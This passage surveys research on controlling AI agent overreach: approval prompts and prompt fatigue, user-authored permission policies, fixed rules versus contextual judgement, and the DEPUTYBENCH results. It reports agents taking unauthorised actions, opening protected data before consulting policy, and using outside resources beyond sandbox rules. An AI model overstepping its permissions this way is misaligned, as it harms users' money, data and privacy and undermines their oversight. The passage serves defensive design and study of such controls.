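When an agent lacks a permission, it can ask the user for it, but these requests can add up quickly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 are necessary and 7 go beyond the day's goals. Five of the actions fall outside the study's four categories of consequence (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information) and run automatically. A user who wanted to approve each of the others individually would have to answer 13 requests in one day.

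Standing rules for each category would reduce that number, but they would be wrong in some cases. In the simulated day, spending, sending and deleting each include both necessary actions and ones that go too far. Always allowing deletion would let through the ones that go too far, while a ban would also block the necessary ones. A single rule works only for private information, where every access in the experiment is an overstep.

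People who receive many requests may start approving them without reading them, which South and colleagues call *prompt fatigue*. In Anthropic's study, few of the paid developers refused a clearly dangerous request, but the study doesn't show how much the number of requests contributed. If people approve too much even when they see few requests, sending fewer won't solve the problem.

Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to make approvals more effective. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. Prudentia shows the agent the policies during planning so it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. SUDP ties each approval to a precise description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. If Maya approves the deletion of one duplicate invoice, the agent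 can't use that approval to delete the whole folder.

### Fixed rules or judgement in context

South and colleagues argue for fixed rules. A rule about resources produces the same result every time, works whether a person, a script or a model makes the request, and is easy to record and audit. It also holds if somebody tricks the model or the model misunderstands its task. Terms such as "sensitive data" or "private emails" mean different things in different contexts, so a model that has to interpret them during a task may get them wrong.

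The argument for judging each action in context is that the right decision often depends on facts that a fixed rule leaves out. For example, an assistant should send the contract to a new supplier only after Maya's manager has approved the deal. A fixed rule would either block the message both before and after the approval or allow it both times, unless somebody remembered to update the rule.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests how well agents make such judgements in company settings. It analyses 6,246 runs, and the action was unauthorised in about half of them. The four strongest set-ups decided 97% to 100% of the unauthorised cases correctly if they had gathered enough evidence before acting. Set-ups using the Doubao-Seed models managed only 55% to 60%.

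In 32.8% of the unauthorised cases, the agent did harm before it had enough evidence to decide. Nearly all the agents read something first, so they differed mainly in when they looked up the policy. GPT-6 Astra looked it up before acting in 93% of runs, and its rate of premature harm was 7.2%. Two other models opened protected data before looking up the policy, or at the same time, in about 46% of runs.

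A harness could enforce the right order by blocking access to protected data until the agent has looked up the policy. The model would still judge each case. This might not bring every agent up to 97%, because the agents that gathered enough evidence chose to do so, and they may have been better at judging or had easier cases.

Anthropic's results also favour combining measures. Unauthorised use of outside resources fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 when Anthropic used three together: a description of the sandbox and its rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and the automatic check of each command before it runs. Anthropic says these measures don't replace a correctly configured sandbox.

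Even an agent with good judgement will make some mistakes if it makes many decisions. At 97% accuracy, an agent that received 100 unauthorised payment requests a day would approve about three of them. A fixed maximum payment wouldn't stop those three, but it would limit how much each could cost.
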